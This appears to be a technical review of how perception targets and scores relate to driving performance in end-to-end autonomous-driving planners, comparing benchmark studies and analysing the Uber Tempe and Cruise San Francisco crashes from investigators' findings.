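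Philion and colleagues tested their measure, PKL, by deleting vehicles from labelled scenes. PKL penalised a deletion more heavily when the vehicle was close or fast, though nobody had programmed it to, while NDS hardly changed. They then showed people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk two short clips of the same scene with different detection errors, and asked which errors were more dangerous. In 75 scenes chosen because PKL and NDS disagreed, 79% of 730 responses agreed with PKL. This suggests that PKL matches people's sense of danger better than NDS does, but the test didn't measure crashes, and some comments suggested that the respondents had misunderstood the task.

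PKL is limited by its planner. Philion and colleagues trained the planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. The position it rated most likely was off by 1.27 metres on average, and its map showed only pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks. PKL doesn't penalise a detector for missing something the planner ignores. In one scene, the detector reported several pedestrians who weren't there while the car waited at a traffic light, and these errors barely affected its PKL score. Philion and colleagues concede that a robotaxi needs to detect people on the pavement accurately, which PKL may not reward.

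Ivanovic and Pavone object that when PKL gets worse, developers can't tell whether the detector or the planner is at fault. They use a cost function instead of a planner. It has six terms, for lane position, heading, progress to a goal, control effort, and present and predicted distance to other road users, and they learn the weights from human driving. The gradient of this cost with respect to a road user's position shows how much a small error there would matter. They then weight each error accordingly:

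planning-aware error = average of f(gradient) · (ordinary error)

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts of the other vehicle's path had the same error by ordinary measures, but one veered towards the self-driving car and the other away from it. The gradient was 0.90 for the first and 0.21 for the second. The weighting therefore distinguishes a dangerous error from a harmless one, but it depends on what the cost function includes, and this one has no term for traffic lights.

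A change in the path can also be a poor guide to its consequences. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, give the example of a traffic cone that isn't there. One false cone may cause a long but harmless detour, while another causes a slight swerve into a real cone. Li and Yang, who worked at the self-driving company QCraft, therefore look at how the planner values its options. For the best action a* and each alternative a, they calculate

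change in preference = [U(a*) − U(a)] with detected objects − [U(a*) − U(a)] with true objects

where U is the value the planner expects from an action. In one of their examples, driving on is worth 0 if the lane is clear and −10 if it means hitting a cone, and hard braking is always worth −5. With the lane clear, driving on is better by 5. If the detector wrongly puts a cone in the lane, driving on becomes worse by 5, a change of −10. The final score is the lowest change over all alternatives.

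The result depends on the planner's driving style. In a test at 14 metres per second (31 miles per hour), Li and Yang hid a stationary obstacle from a comfort-oriented planner that never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared. The most serious miss was at 30 metres, about the car's stopping distance. Misses at 20 and 25 metres counted for less because the car would have hit the obstacle anyway. Even then, ignoring any delay, braking over 20 metres would have cut the impact speed from 14 to 6 metres per second, which could save a pedestrian's life.

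Li and Yang also scored a detector repeatedly during training. NDS tended to rise over all 15 passes through the data, but neither PKL nor their own score improved significantly after the seventh pass. This suggests that the later training improved detections that made little difference to the plan. It doesn't prove that driving stopped improving, because they didn't test each version by having it drive.

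### How well detection scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues trained eight kinds of lidar detector and kept two versions of each, one from halfway through training and one from the end. They put all 16 into the same driving system in the CARLA simulator, with a learned planner called PlanT, and ran each on 36 routes through heavy traffic. The planner received the true lane and traffic-light information, so only the detection of other road users varied. They then compared each detector's offline scores with its collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions.

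| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision, adjusted for heading errors | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Shift in the path's last point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

(All values are shown as positive.) The ordinary detection scores predicted driving well, and better than the two measures based on the planner did.

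This is consistent with the example of the parked car and the child, because a detector that finds more cars usually finds more children too. Over many scenes, a higher score therefore tends to go with fewer dangerous misses. The correlation is less helpful for choosing between two good detectors with similar scores, because the half-trained versions widened the range of quality and made a strong correlation easier to obtain. With only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.85 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, so the order of the scores in the table is uncertain.

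The study is also weak evidence against PKL or Li and Yang's score, because Schreier and colleagues tested neither. The planner-based measures they tested were distances between two paths, which, like imitation error, don't reflect whether the car would hit anything.

Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96, but lowered the correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which complete less of their routes. The perception score that best predicts safety may therefore be a worse predictor of how well the whole trip goes.

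These results come from one planner that took the detected boxes as input. In a network where the boxes are only an auxiliary output, better boxes may not change the path at all. Scores for the driving output itself can also predict closed-loop driving less well than these detection scores did. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the best such score had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score in CARLA, and NAVSIM's PDM score was a worse predictor in CARLA than in nuPlan. The two studies tested different systems, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.

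### Training perception on the paths the car might take

Developers can choose perception targets that matter to the path instead of correcting the score afterwards. *Planning-Aligned Pretraining of BEV Representations with Sparse Action-Conditioned Targets* (Song and Hwang, 2026) describes PAVER, a method that does this. Before the rest of the system learns to drive, PAVER uses such targets to train the network that builds the BEV map.

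PAVER starts with a single lidar sweep. A program marks each cell of a top-down grid as free if a laser beam passed through it, occupied if a beam ended there, and unknown otherwise. It then uses simple rules to combine different accelerations and turning rates into possible motions from the car's current speed. At each half-second step along a motion, the program checks five points across the width of the car. The targets are the share of points that are occupied, called risk, and the share that are unknown. If a motion would clip a parked van, two of the five points might fall on the van and one in the hidden space behind it, giving a risk of 0.4 and an unknown share of 0.2.

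The network has to predict these two numbers from camera images. To make the task harder, PAVER hides the BEV features in the corridors along the possible motions, so the network must use the remaining features. A small head of about 10,000 parameters receives the car's position, heading and speed at that step and outputs the two numbers. After this stage, Song and Hwang discard the head and train the whole driving system with its usual detection, map, forecasting and planning targets.

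They tested the method mainly on VAD-Tiny, the smaller version of VAD, using nuScenes:

| Pre-training | Planning error (m) | Collision rate | Forecast error (m) | NDS | Map score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.662 | 0.513% | 0.905 | 0.338 | 0.419 |
| Hidden corridors only | 0.655 | 0.523% | 0.808 | 0.396 | 0.443 |
| Motion input only | 0.705 | 0.550% | 0.797 | 0.388 | 0.445 |
| Both (PAVER) | 0.603 | 0.187% | 0.803 | 0.397 | 0.439 |
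| PAVER with depth estimated from images | 0.563 | 0.560% | 0.831 | 0.386 | 0.439 |
| Detection and map labels | 0.504 | 0.190% | 0.805 | 0.361 | 0.397 |

Of the first four versions, the full PAVER method had the lowest planning error and collision rate, but the partial versions did better on mapping, and one did better on forecasting. The version with only the motion input had the best map score but nearly three times the full method's collision rate. Replacing lidar with estimated depth left the map score unchanged but tripled the collision rate.

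In the last row, pre-training on ordinary detection and map labels gave a lower planning error than PAVER and almost the same collision rate, despite the worst map score in the table. PAVER's main advantage over that version is that it needs no human labels for pre-training. Neither version's results support the idea that the best map produces the best path.

The collision rates are also based on few collisions. Over 6,019 test frames, the fall from 0.513% to 0.187% is roughly from 31 collisions to 11, and these tests were open-loop. On the larger VAD-Base, PAVER reduced the planning error but raised the collision rate from 0.31% to 0.40%. Song and Hwang also ran closed-loop tests with UniAD-Tiny in CARLA. The driving score rose from 48 to 59 because the car completed more of its routes, but its infraction score worsened from 0.85 to 0.79. They drove only nine routes, once each, so the result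 is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Another approach changes which parts of the scene the planner uses. *Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) describes a system called VeteranAD, which starts with 20 typical paths taken from human driving. For the first moment on each path, it projects the car's expected position into the camera images and the BEV map and gathers features from around that point. It also takes into account how far other road users are from the point. The planner uses this information to adjust the position, then moves on to the next moment. For a path that passes the parked van, the system therefore gathers features from the space beside the van before it settles the car's position there.

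VeteranAD scored 90.2 on NAVSIM's navtest scenes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its guided search with ordinary attention, which isn't directed to set locations, the score fell to 87.5. This is fairly direct evidence that focusing perception along the path helps the planner, at least as measured by PDMS. VeteranAD makes the planner's use of perception more selective, but the perception losses still count every labelled box and map cell, relevant or not.

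### What tomorrow's planner might need

A serious objection to fitting perception to a planner is that the perception network can inherit the planner's limitations. Suppose today's planner never leaves the road. A planner-based score then doesn't reward recognising that a grass verge is level, and a network trained on that score may stop learning it. If it does, and engineers later want the car to swerve onto the verge to avoid a child, a new planner trained on top of that network can't easily make up for the missing information.

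Li and Yang acknowledge part of this problem. They say developers should compare only scores from the same planner, so a company that replaces its planner must also rescore its old detectors.

PAVER is less exposed to this problem because its possible motions come from simple rules rather than a trained planner's habits. The second stage of training also uses ordinary perception targets, so the network still learns about objects outside the corridors. But Song and Hwang note that regions no motion passes through receive no direct supervision during pre-training. PAVER's targets also describe a single moment, so a pedestrian walking towards the car's path doesn't count as a risk until she is in it. Like drivable-space labels, they also leave out traffic lights. PAVER's targets are therefore a reasonable addition to ordinary perception targets but a poor replacement for them.

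Ivanovic and Pavone's weighting offers some protection too. Their proposed versions of f are never below 1, so every error keeps at least its ordinary weight and errors that matter to the plan get more. They proposed this for evaluation and left its use in training to future research. A training loss weighted this way would penalise missing the child ahead more heavily, but it would still penalise missing the car parked 60 metres behind, which could matter to a later planner that has to reverse out of a blocked street.

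## What happens to driving when perception targets are removed or replaced?

The most direct way to test whether a planner needs a perception target is to remove the target. Some researchers remove it before training, so the backbone never learns from it. Others train with the target and then switch off its head or blank out its output, which shows only whether the planner relies on that output while driving.

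### UniAD's chain of tasks

Hu and colleagues chose UniAD's tasks to help the planner and linked them in a chain. A tracking module finds road users in the BEV map and follows them from frame to frame, while a mapping module picks out lanes, crossings and drivable space. A forecasting module takes features from both and predicts where each road user will go. It treats the car as one more road user, so the car's features reflect how the car might interact with the others. An occupancy module then predicts which cells each road user will fill. The planner combines the car's features from the forecasting module with the navigation command (left, right or straight on) and uses the BEV map to produce a path.

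The modules pass on feature vectors instead of bounding boxes, so a wrong box doesn't necessarily ruin the planned path. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the path stayed reasonable even though the tracking module missed objects or got their headings badly wrong.

A last step runs only while the car drives. It shifts the path to minimise

a · (distance from the original path)² + b · (closeness to cells predicted to be occupied)

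where a and b are weights set by hand.

The team then trained versions of the system with different tasks and compared their plans with recorded drives from nuScenes:

| Tasks in training | Average path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| All tasks, each with a separate head | 1.154 m | 0.941% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping and forecasting, linked | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
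| All tasks, linked | 1.004 m | 0.430% |

The version with separate heads was trained on the same labels as the full system but did worse than the version with no intermediate targets. In this experiment, the targets helped only when the planner could use the modules that predicted them.

Most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy module, but that module also enables a final correction to the planned path. In another test, adding this correction cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, while slightly increasing the path error. The module's benefit may therefore come partly from the correction and only partly from its effect on the backbone's training.

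### What better scoring changed

In *PARA-Drive* (2024), Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues first examined how researchers score plans on nuScenes and found serious faults. They then rebuilt UniAD so that they could add or remove any module or link.

UniAD's scoring method excluded pedestrians. It also used a coarse grid and kept the car's outline parallel to the grid even when the car was turning, so it recorded false collisions for the human driver's own path 0.38% of the time. Weng and colleagues eliminated these false collisions by rotating the outline with the car and using a finer grid. With these corrections, UniAD's collision rate was 0.08%, and it rose to 0.40% when they counted pedestrians, so about four in five of its collisions in this test were with pedestrians. UniAD's own comparison of tasks used the original score, so it provides no evidence about collisions with pedestrians.

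Weng and colleagues next removed two of UniAD's links, the one that passed map features to the forecasting module and the one used for the final correction to the path. The collision rate fell from 0.40% to 0.13%, and path error fell from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. The map features were noisy, and the correction, though meant to improve safety, tended to produce zigzag paths near several objects.

This led the team to a parallel design, PARA-Drive, in which the planner reads only the BEV map and the navigation command, plus data on the car's own motion if engineers choose to supply it. The other heads still help train the features in the map. To test whether each target was necessary, Weng and colleagues removed them one at a time from a version of this kind:

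| Targets in training | Collision rate | Path error | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map, occupancy and forecasts | 0.20% | 0.57 m | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| No map | 0.16% | 0.53 m | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| No occupancy | 0.64% | 0.82 m | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| No forecasts | 0.60% | 0.86 m | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Removing the map target slightly reduced collisions and path error, the two usual measures, but the car left its lane two and a half times as often. Judged by the usual measures alone, the planner would have seemed not to need the map target.

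Removing either occupancy or forecasts harmed driving much more, though engineers could reverse the harm. When the planner received the forecasting module's features directly, it drove just as well without the occupancy target, and its collision rate was 0.14%. Occupancy and forecasts describe the same future in two forms, so a planner that receives one may not need the other.

These results conflict with UniAD's, where separate heads did more harm than good. The design and scoring both differ, so it's unclear which finding would hold for a new system. Still, the conflict is evidence against any general claim that auxiliary supervision helps or hurts.

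The team also tested the planner without the BEV map, giving it only the other modules' outputs. It collided in 0.97% of cases when it received boxes from the forecasting module and in 0.14% when it received that module's features. Boxes evidently leave out much of what the planner needs, as critics of the classical design have long argued.

PARA-Drive's planner doesn't depend on the outputs of the other heads, so engineers can switch them off on the road, or run them less often for displays and safety checks, without changing the planned path. With the heads off, the system ran 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. Weng and colleagues mostly used a smaller image network, which detected objects less accurately than UniAD (mean average precision of 32% against 38%), but PARA-Drive still collided less than half as often as UniAD.

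### Small differences and few collisions

GaussianAD describes a scene with 25,600 Gaussians, which are soft 3D blobs that each have a position, a shape and a class. Zheng and colleagues trained it on occupancy labels alone, then added other targets one at a time. The collision rate was 0.62% with occupancy alone, 0.58% after adding boxes, 0.58% after adding the map, and 0.42% after adding forecasts of other road users' movements. The path error stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 metres. Zheng and colleagues conclude that forecasts help most because the system learns from them where paths might cross.

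That is plausible and agrees with PARA-Drive, but another of their tests gives reason for caution. When they discarded the 40% of blobs whose class was least certain, perception got slightly worse, but the collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.44%. Adding forecasts lowered it only slightly more, so a difference of that size may be chance. They also didn't train a version without any perception target, so the experiment can't show what the first perception target contributed.

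Yin, Kan and Watzenig (2025), in *MAP*, used the other kind of test. They took UniV2X, which has a similar chain of modules to UniAD and also receives sensor data from outside the car, and blanked out one module's output at a time:

| Output removed | Path error | Collision rate | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.46 m | 0.34% | 0.74% |
| Tracking | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.89% |
| Map | 3.46 m | 0.44% | 0.74% |
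| Forecasts | 3.43 m | 0.74% | 0.94% |

They call the loss of performance marginal and suspect that the baseline fails to use what its modules produce. The path error hardly changed, which fits that view, but the collision rate more than doubled without tracking or forecasts. That increase rests on very few collisions, however. The rates change in steps of about 0.15 percentage points, which implies a test set of roughly 675 frames. On that estimate, at 4.5 seconds ahead, the full system had four collisions, the version without tracking had seven, and the version without forecasts had eight.

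Yin and colleagues' planner, MAP, keeps only the mapping module and data on the car's current motion. Its path error was 2.48 metres, much lower than UniV2X's, but its collision rate was higher, at 0.94%. They think the higher collision rate is probably due to the missing tracking, forecasting and occupancy modules. MAP still won its track of a 2025 competition, although it also collided more often than UniV2X on the competition's test set. Path error made up half of the competition score, and reducing it by a third of a metre earned as many points as lowering the collision rate by one percentage point.

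Waymo researchers reported in 2024 that EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Google's Gemini, benefited from being trained jointly to plan, detect objects and map the road. A large pre-trained network may still benefit from learning perception tasks.

The results for UniAD, PARA-Drive, GaussianAD and MAP are all open-loop scores, which Weng and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. AD-MLP, which uses no cameras, showed that path error on nuScenes hardly changes when perception is missing, so a low path error can't show that perception is unnecessary. In the 686 nuScenes frames that involve turning or changing lanes, AD-MLP still had a lower path error than UniAD but collided about six times as often. Collision and lane-keeping results are therefore more informative than path error, even though they depend on few events.

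### Predicting the next scene

If engineers drop the perception labels, the network again has little to learn from except the dozen numbers that describe the path. A latent world model adds a training signal from the camera images recorded a moment later, which every recording already contains. It is called "latent" because it predicts the features the backbone will extract from those images, rather than the images themselves. To predict how those features change when the car moves, the network has to represent where things are and how they are moving.

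LAW, the best-known early system of this kind, predicts one future per scene. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World4Drive*, extended the idea to several possible futures. Their system trains as follows:

1. The backbone turns the camera images into features. A separate depth model estimates the distance of each pixel, and the system adds the resulting 3D positions to the features. It also combines them with features from the previous frame.
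2. A planning head proposes six paths for the current navigation command. The starting points for these are six typical destinations, which the team found by grouping the endpoints of 8,192 typical paths.
3. For each of the six paths, the world model predicts the features that the backbone would extract later if the car took that path.
4. The program runs the backbone on the images that the cameras recorded at that later moment and compares the result with the six predictions. The prediction with the smallest squared error wins.
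5. Training reduces the winner's error and moves the winning path towards the human's. It also teaches a small scoring network to recognise the winner from the predicted features alone.

On the road the later images don't exist yet, so the car takes the path that the scoring network rates highest.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a parked van 25 metres ahead, and the recorded driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared. After 1.5 seconds the van is 14.5 metres away. Without braking, it would be 10 metres away. The prediction for the braking path should match the recorded images better, so World4Drive selects that path. SparseDrive also trains only the best of several forecasts, but it chooses by position rather than by how the scene would look.

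The full loss is

L = 0.2 · L_objects + 0.2 · L_future + 0.5 · L_score + 1.0 · L_path

A network could make L_future zero by producing identical features for every scene. The other terms prevent this, since identical features would be useless for planning a path.

L_objects is a perception loss. Another model, Grounded-SAM, finds objects that match a text prompt and marks their pixels, and World4Drive learns to reproduce these masks. On nuScenes, the parts contributed as follows:

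| Version | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| LAW, trained with perception labels | 0.49 m | 0.19% |
| LAW, without them | 0.61 m | 0.30% |
| Several futures, no outside models | 0.55 m | 0.25% |
| The same, with estimated depth | 0.51 m | 0.29% |
| The same, with depth and object masks (World4Drive) | 0.50 m | 0.16% |
| World4Drive without the world model | 0.61 m | 0.36% |

LAW performed clearly worse without perception labels, and World4Drive recovered the loss. To do so, it needed both its world model and its masks, which nearly halved the collision rate. These results support predicting the future as a complement to perception targets more strongly than as a replacement for them.

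These results are also open-loop, and the fall in the collision rate from 0.30% to 0.16% over 6,019 frames is a drop from about 18 collisions to about 10. The comparison with older systems is unreliable too, because it lists path errors of 1.03 metres for UniAD and 0.72 metres for VAD, an earlier planner, although Weng and colleagues had shown that the two figures were averaged differently. UniAD's error is 0.76 metres by VAD's method.

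On NAVSIM, World4Drive scored a PDMS of 85.1, compared with 83.8 for LAW without labels and 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, which uses perception labels and lidar. Work on this approach has continued with systems such as SSR and Latent-WAM (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues, Latent-WAM also uses knowledge of objects and geometry from pre-trained models and reached an EPDMS of 89.3 on navtest.

### Copying a vision foundation model

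Zhang and colleagues' own method, ViRA, trains the backbone to organise a scene the way a vision foundation model does. During training, both networks receive the same images. The foundation model stays frozen, and two extra losses pull the backbone's features towards its features:

L = L_planner + 1.0 · L_spatial + 0.1 · L_scene

L_spatial trains the planner to relate parts of a scene to each other as the foundation model does. For each patch, the foundation model's features give a probability distribution over all patches, with high values for closely related ones. The loss is the average KL-divergence between this distribution and the planner's. For a patch on a pedestrian's legs, the foundation model might put 80% of the probability on the rest of her body and 20% on the road. The divergence is 0.53 if the planner puts 30% on the body and 70% on the road, but 0.03 if it puts 70% on the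 body and 30% on the road. Reducing the loss therefore teaches the backbone to associate the legs with the body without pedestrian labels.

L_scene trains the planner to produce a summary of each whole scene that is closer to the foundation model's summary of that scene than to the foundation model's summaries of other scenes in the same training batch. Either loss alone improved the score by a point or less, while the two together improved it by 5.4 points.

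The developers discard the foundation model after training, so it adds no work for the car's computer. One planner scored 83.7 with ViRA and took 20 milliseconds per plan. When the team instead used a foundation model as the planner's backbone in the car, it scored 83.8 but took 65 milliseconds per plan and had five times as many parameters.

To see whether such features can replace perception labels, Zhang and colleagues trained a camera-only version of TransFuser with and without its usual targets, a labelled top-down map and the positions of other road users. They repeated this for five foundation models and for one with random, untrained parameters. The table gives the EPDMS on navtest:

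| Features to copy | With perception labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Untrained model | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| SAM3 | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| DA3 | 89.1 | 87.2 |
| VGGT | 89.3 | 87.6 |
| DVGT | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| DINOv3 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

Perception labels alone raised the score by one point, and a good foundation model raised it by five or six. The untrained model lowered the score, so the gain comes from the foundation models' pretraining and not from the extra losses themselves.

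With labels, the scores for the five foundation models lay within 0.5 points of each other, but the spread grew to 2.7 points without them. The labels therefore reduced the effect of choosing a poor model. With DINOv3, the planner no longer needed labels. It scored 0.3 points higher without them, but each figure is a single score, so that difference could easily be noise.

The labels also made so little difference because TransFuser had hardly learned some of them. On its top-down map, the overlap between predicted and actual pedestrian areas was 0.0% without ViRA and at most 0.2% with it, compared with 27% to 34% for vehicles. Removing a pedestrian target that the network never learned can't show how much a well-learned one would help driving.

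The team then applied the method to DiffusionDrive, which produces a path by gradually refining a noisy one. Trained to copy DINOv3 without perception labels, it scored 92.3, the best result in their comparison. The next best planner, Discrete-WAM, scored 90.4. DiffusionDrive had scored 91.9 with labels and a different foundation model.

The new planner's lead over Discrete-WAM comes mainly from progress, where it scored 98.2 against 90.5. Progress has a weight of 5 out of 16, so this gap alone is worth up to 2.4 points, more than the whole lead. The new planner was also ahead on comfort, but it was slightly worse at avoiding collisions (98.3 against 98.5) and stayed on the road less often (96.8 against 98.2). The original DiffusionDrive scored only 87.5 on progress, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why copying a foundation model's features should raise that score so much. Until someone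 explains the increase, the ranking deserves less trust than the comparison within TransFuser.

### What "annotation-free" leaves out

World4Drive describes its system as free of perception annotations, meaning that it needs no hand-drawn boxes or maps for the driving data. The system still learns about depth and objects from models that other people trained, often on labelled data. In those cases, the perception target has moved from the driving dataset into the training of another model.

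Using Grounded-SAM masks instead of hand-drawn boxes lets a company train on drives recorded in a new city without paying anyone to label them. But someone still has to list the objects to look for in the Grounded-SAM prompt, which brings back a fixed set of classes. World4Drive also keeps only high-confidence masks, which removes many errors but probably also removes objects such as a mattress on the motorway or a half-hidden child.

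World4Drive also still relies on depth. It adds the estimated positions to the features its planner uses, so the car needs a depth estimate whenever it drives. Depth is therefore an interface here, and its errors can affect the planned path. At night, World4Drive's path error was 0.76 metres, compared with 0.67 metres for LAW, which has no depth model. However, World4Drive had fewer collisions than LAW at night, so the depth model may not be the cause of the larger path error.

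ViRA's planner copies features rather than named objects, which makes the knowledge it takes on harder to inspect. An engineer can see from a mask that a cyclist is missing, but not from the list of numbers that makes up a feature. Zhang and colleagues warn that foundation models may carry biases from the places, weather and traffic in their training data, and that a planner could inherit them.

Their results also weaken the objection. DINOv3 learned from images without human labels, while SAM3 learned to outline objects from labelled examples. If hidden labels were the main source of the gain, SAM3 should have been the better replacement for TransFuser's perception targets. Instead, it was the worst of the five replacements, and DINOv3 was the best. This planner seems to benefit more from general visual knowledge than from object-specific knowledge.

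Testing still depends on labels, even for a planner trained without them. NAVSIM can detect collisions and departures from the road only because its data include a map and the positions of other road users. A company that stopped labelling altogether couldn't score its planner this way.

### Harder tests

Scores are much lower on the difficult navhard scenes, where ViRA raised TransFuser from 27.6 to 31.7 and DiffusionDrive from 30.5 to 35.8. The largest gain, from 32.8 to 49.2, was for a simplified version of the planner Rap that uses no perception labels and chooses from a fixed set of paths. A rule-based planner given the true positions of other road users scored 56.6.

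Zhang and colleagues also ran the planners in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator built from real camera images, without any further training. Its score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a measure of safety and comfort along the way:

| Planner | navhard, with ViRA | HUGSIM, original | HUGSIM, with ViRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 31.7 | 22.1 | 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 35.8 | 22.2 | 28.6 |
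| Rap (simplified) | 49.2 | 7.3 | 10.3 |

All three improved, which is better evidence than any open-loop gain. But even the best completed only 43% of its routes on average, and TransFuser got slightly worse with ViRA on the most extreme scenarios. The simplified Rap fell from first place on navhard to last in HUGSIM, where it completed 12% of its routes. It is the only one of the three that trained without perception labels, but its cameras, path selection and training schedule also differ from the others', so the missing labels may not have contributed to the drop.

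A closed-loop test of TransFuser with and without labels could settle this, but Zhang and colleagues compare the two only on navtest. They also did not report navhard or HUGSIM scores for the label-free planner that reached 92.3.

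## When has an intermediate objective worked against the final goal on the road?

Those tests all used simulation or recorded drives. For driving on public roads, the records of a few crashes and recalls are detailed enough to compare what the software computed with what the situation required.

Two US agencies hold most of these records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. A software recall usually means an update. The company must file a report with NHTSA, so the description of the defect is the company's own account.

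### Uber in Tempe: the changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel. The system had separate stages for perception, prediction and planning rather than being end-to-end, and investigators could read each stage's output. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from this data.

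The perception software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The prediction software used the label to give the object a likely goal, such as following its lane, and combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. If the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave no goal to objects labelled "other", so it predicted that they would stay where they were.

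| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
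| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. A few consecutive positions would have shown this, but the software kept deleting them. The deletions can't fully explain the error, though, because the label stayed the same from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software still predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a cyclist normally would.

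Labelling the woman as a pedestrian would have helped. Uber's software gave pedestrians a crossing goal only near a crosswalk, but elsewhere it could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed and direction, as long as the label stayed the same. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters.

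### One second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a jerk above 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily.

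Uber relied on the operator to act during that second, but the system did not alert her when it began, and she had been looking down towards her phone. After that, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so would prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

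The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much each restriction mattered. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. If it had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. But with jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach that level, so even without the one-second delay the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. These estimates, which ignore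 any mechanical delay in the brakes, suggest that removing the one-second delay would have achieved little unless Uber also raised the jerk limit.

Uber may have chosen its original limit to give a smooth ride, since it was close to the one nuPlan uses to test comfort, but the NTSB did not establish that. The limit mattered only because the prediction had failed. When the software first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in time by braking steadily at 4 metres per second squared.

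Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time.

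### The case for holding back

A car that brakes hard unnecessarily can cause a crash too. Suppose it brakes at 7 metres per second squared from 45 miles per hour, with another car one second behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 23 miles per hour faster than the first is moving. If the first car had slowed at 2 metres per second squared, the gap would still be almost 18 metres when the second driver began to brake, and the difference in speed would be less than 7 miles per hour.

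False alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If a system wrongly detects an emergency once every 100 miles and encounters a real one every 10,000, about 99% of its emergency stops will be mistakes. Limits on sudden braking therefore serve safety as well as comfort. NAVSIM has the opposite weakness to Uber's design, since it does little to discourage a planner from braking needlessly.

This argument justifies checking a hazard before an emergency stop, but not what Uber's software did next. After one second the hazard was still there, so a false alarm had become less likely. The software nevertheless ruled out hard braking because braking could no longer prevent the crash. It didn't account for the reduction in impact speed, which can decide whether a pedestrian survives.

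Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 miles per hour.

### Cruise in San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, ran over her with its left wheel and stopped. It then moved off, dragging her with it.

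The most detailed technical findings come from Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the root cause. The findings are unflattering to Cruise, even though Exponent was working for it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the taxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before the impact, so it would have scored perfectly on a perception benchmark that ended at that moment.

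After the impact, most of the pedestrian's body was below the lidar's field of view. Her lower legs remained visible to a left-side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The software also mistook the frontal impact for a side collision. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* reports that Exponent concluded the taxi could have stayed where it was. Instead, it drove on for about 6 metres at almost 8 miles per hour.

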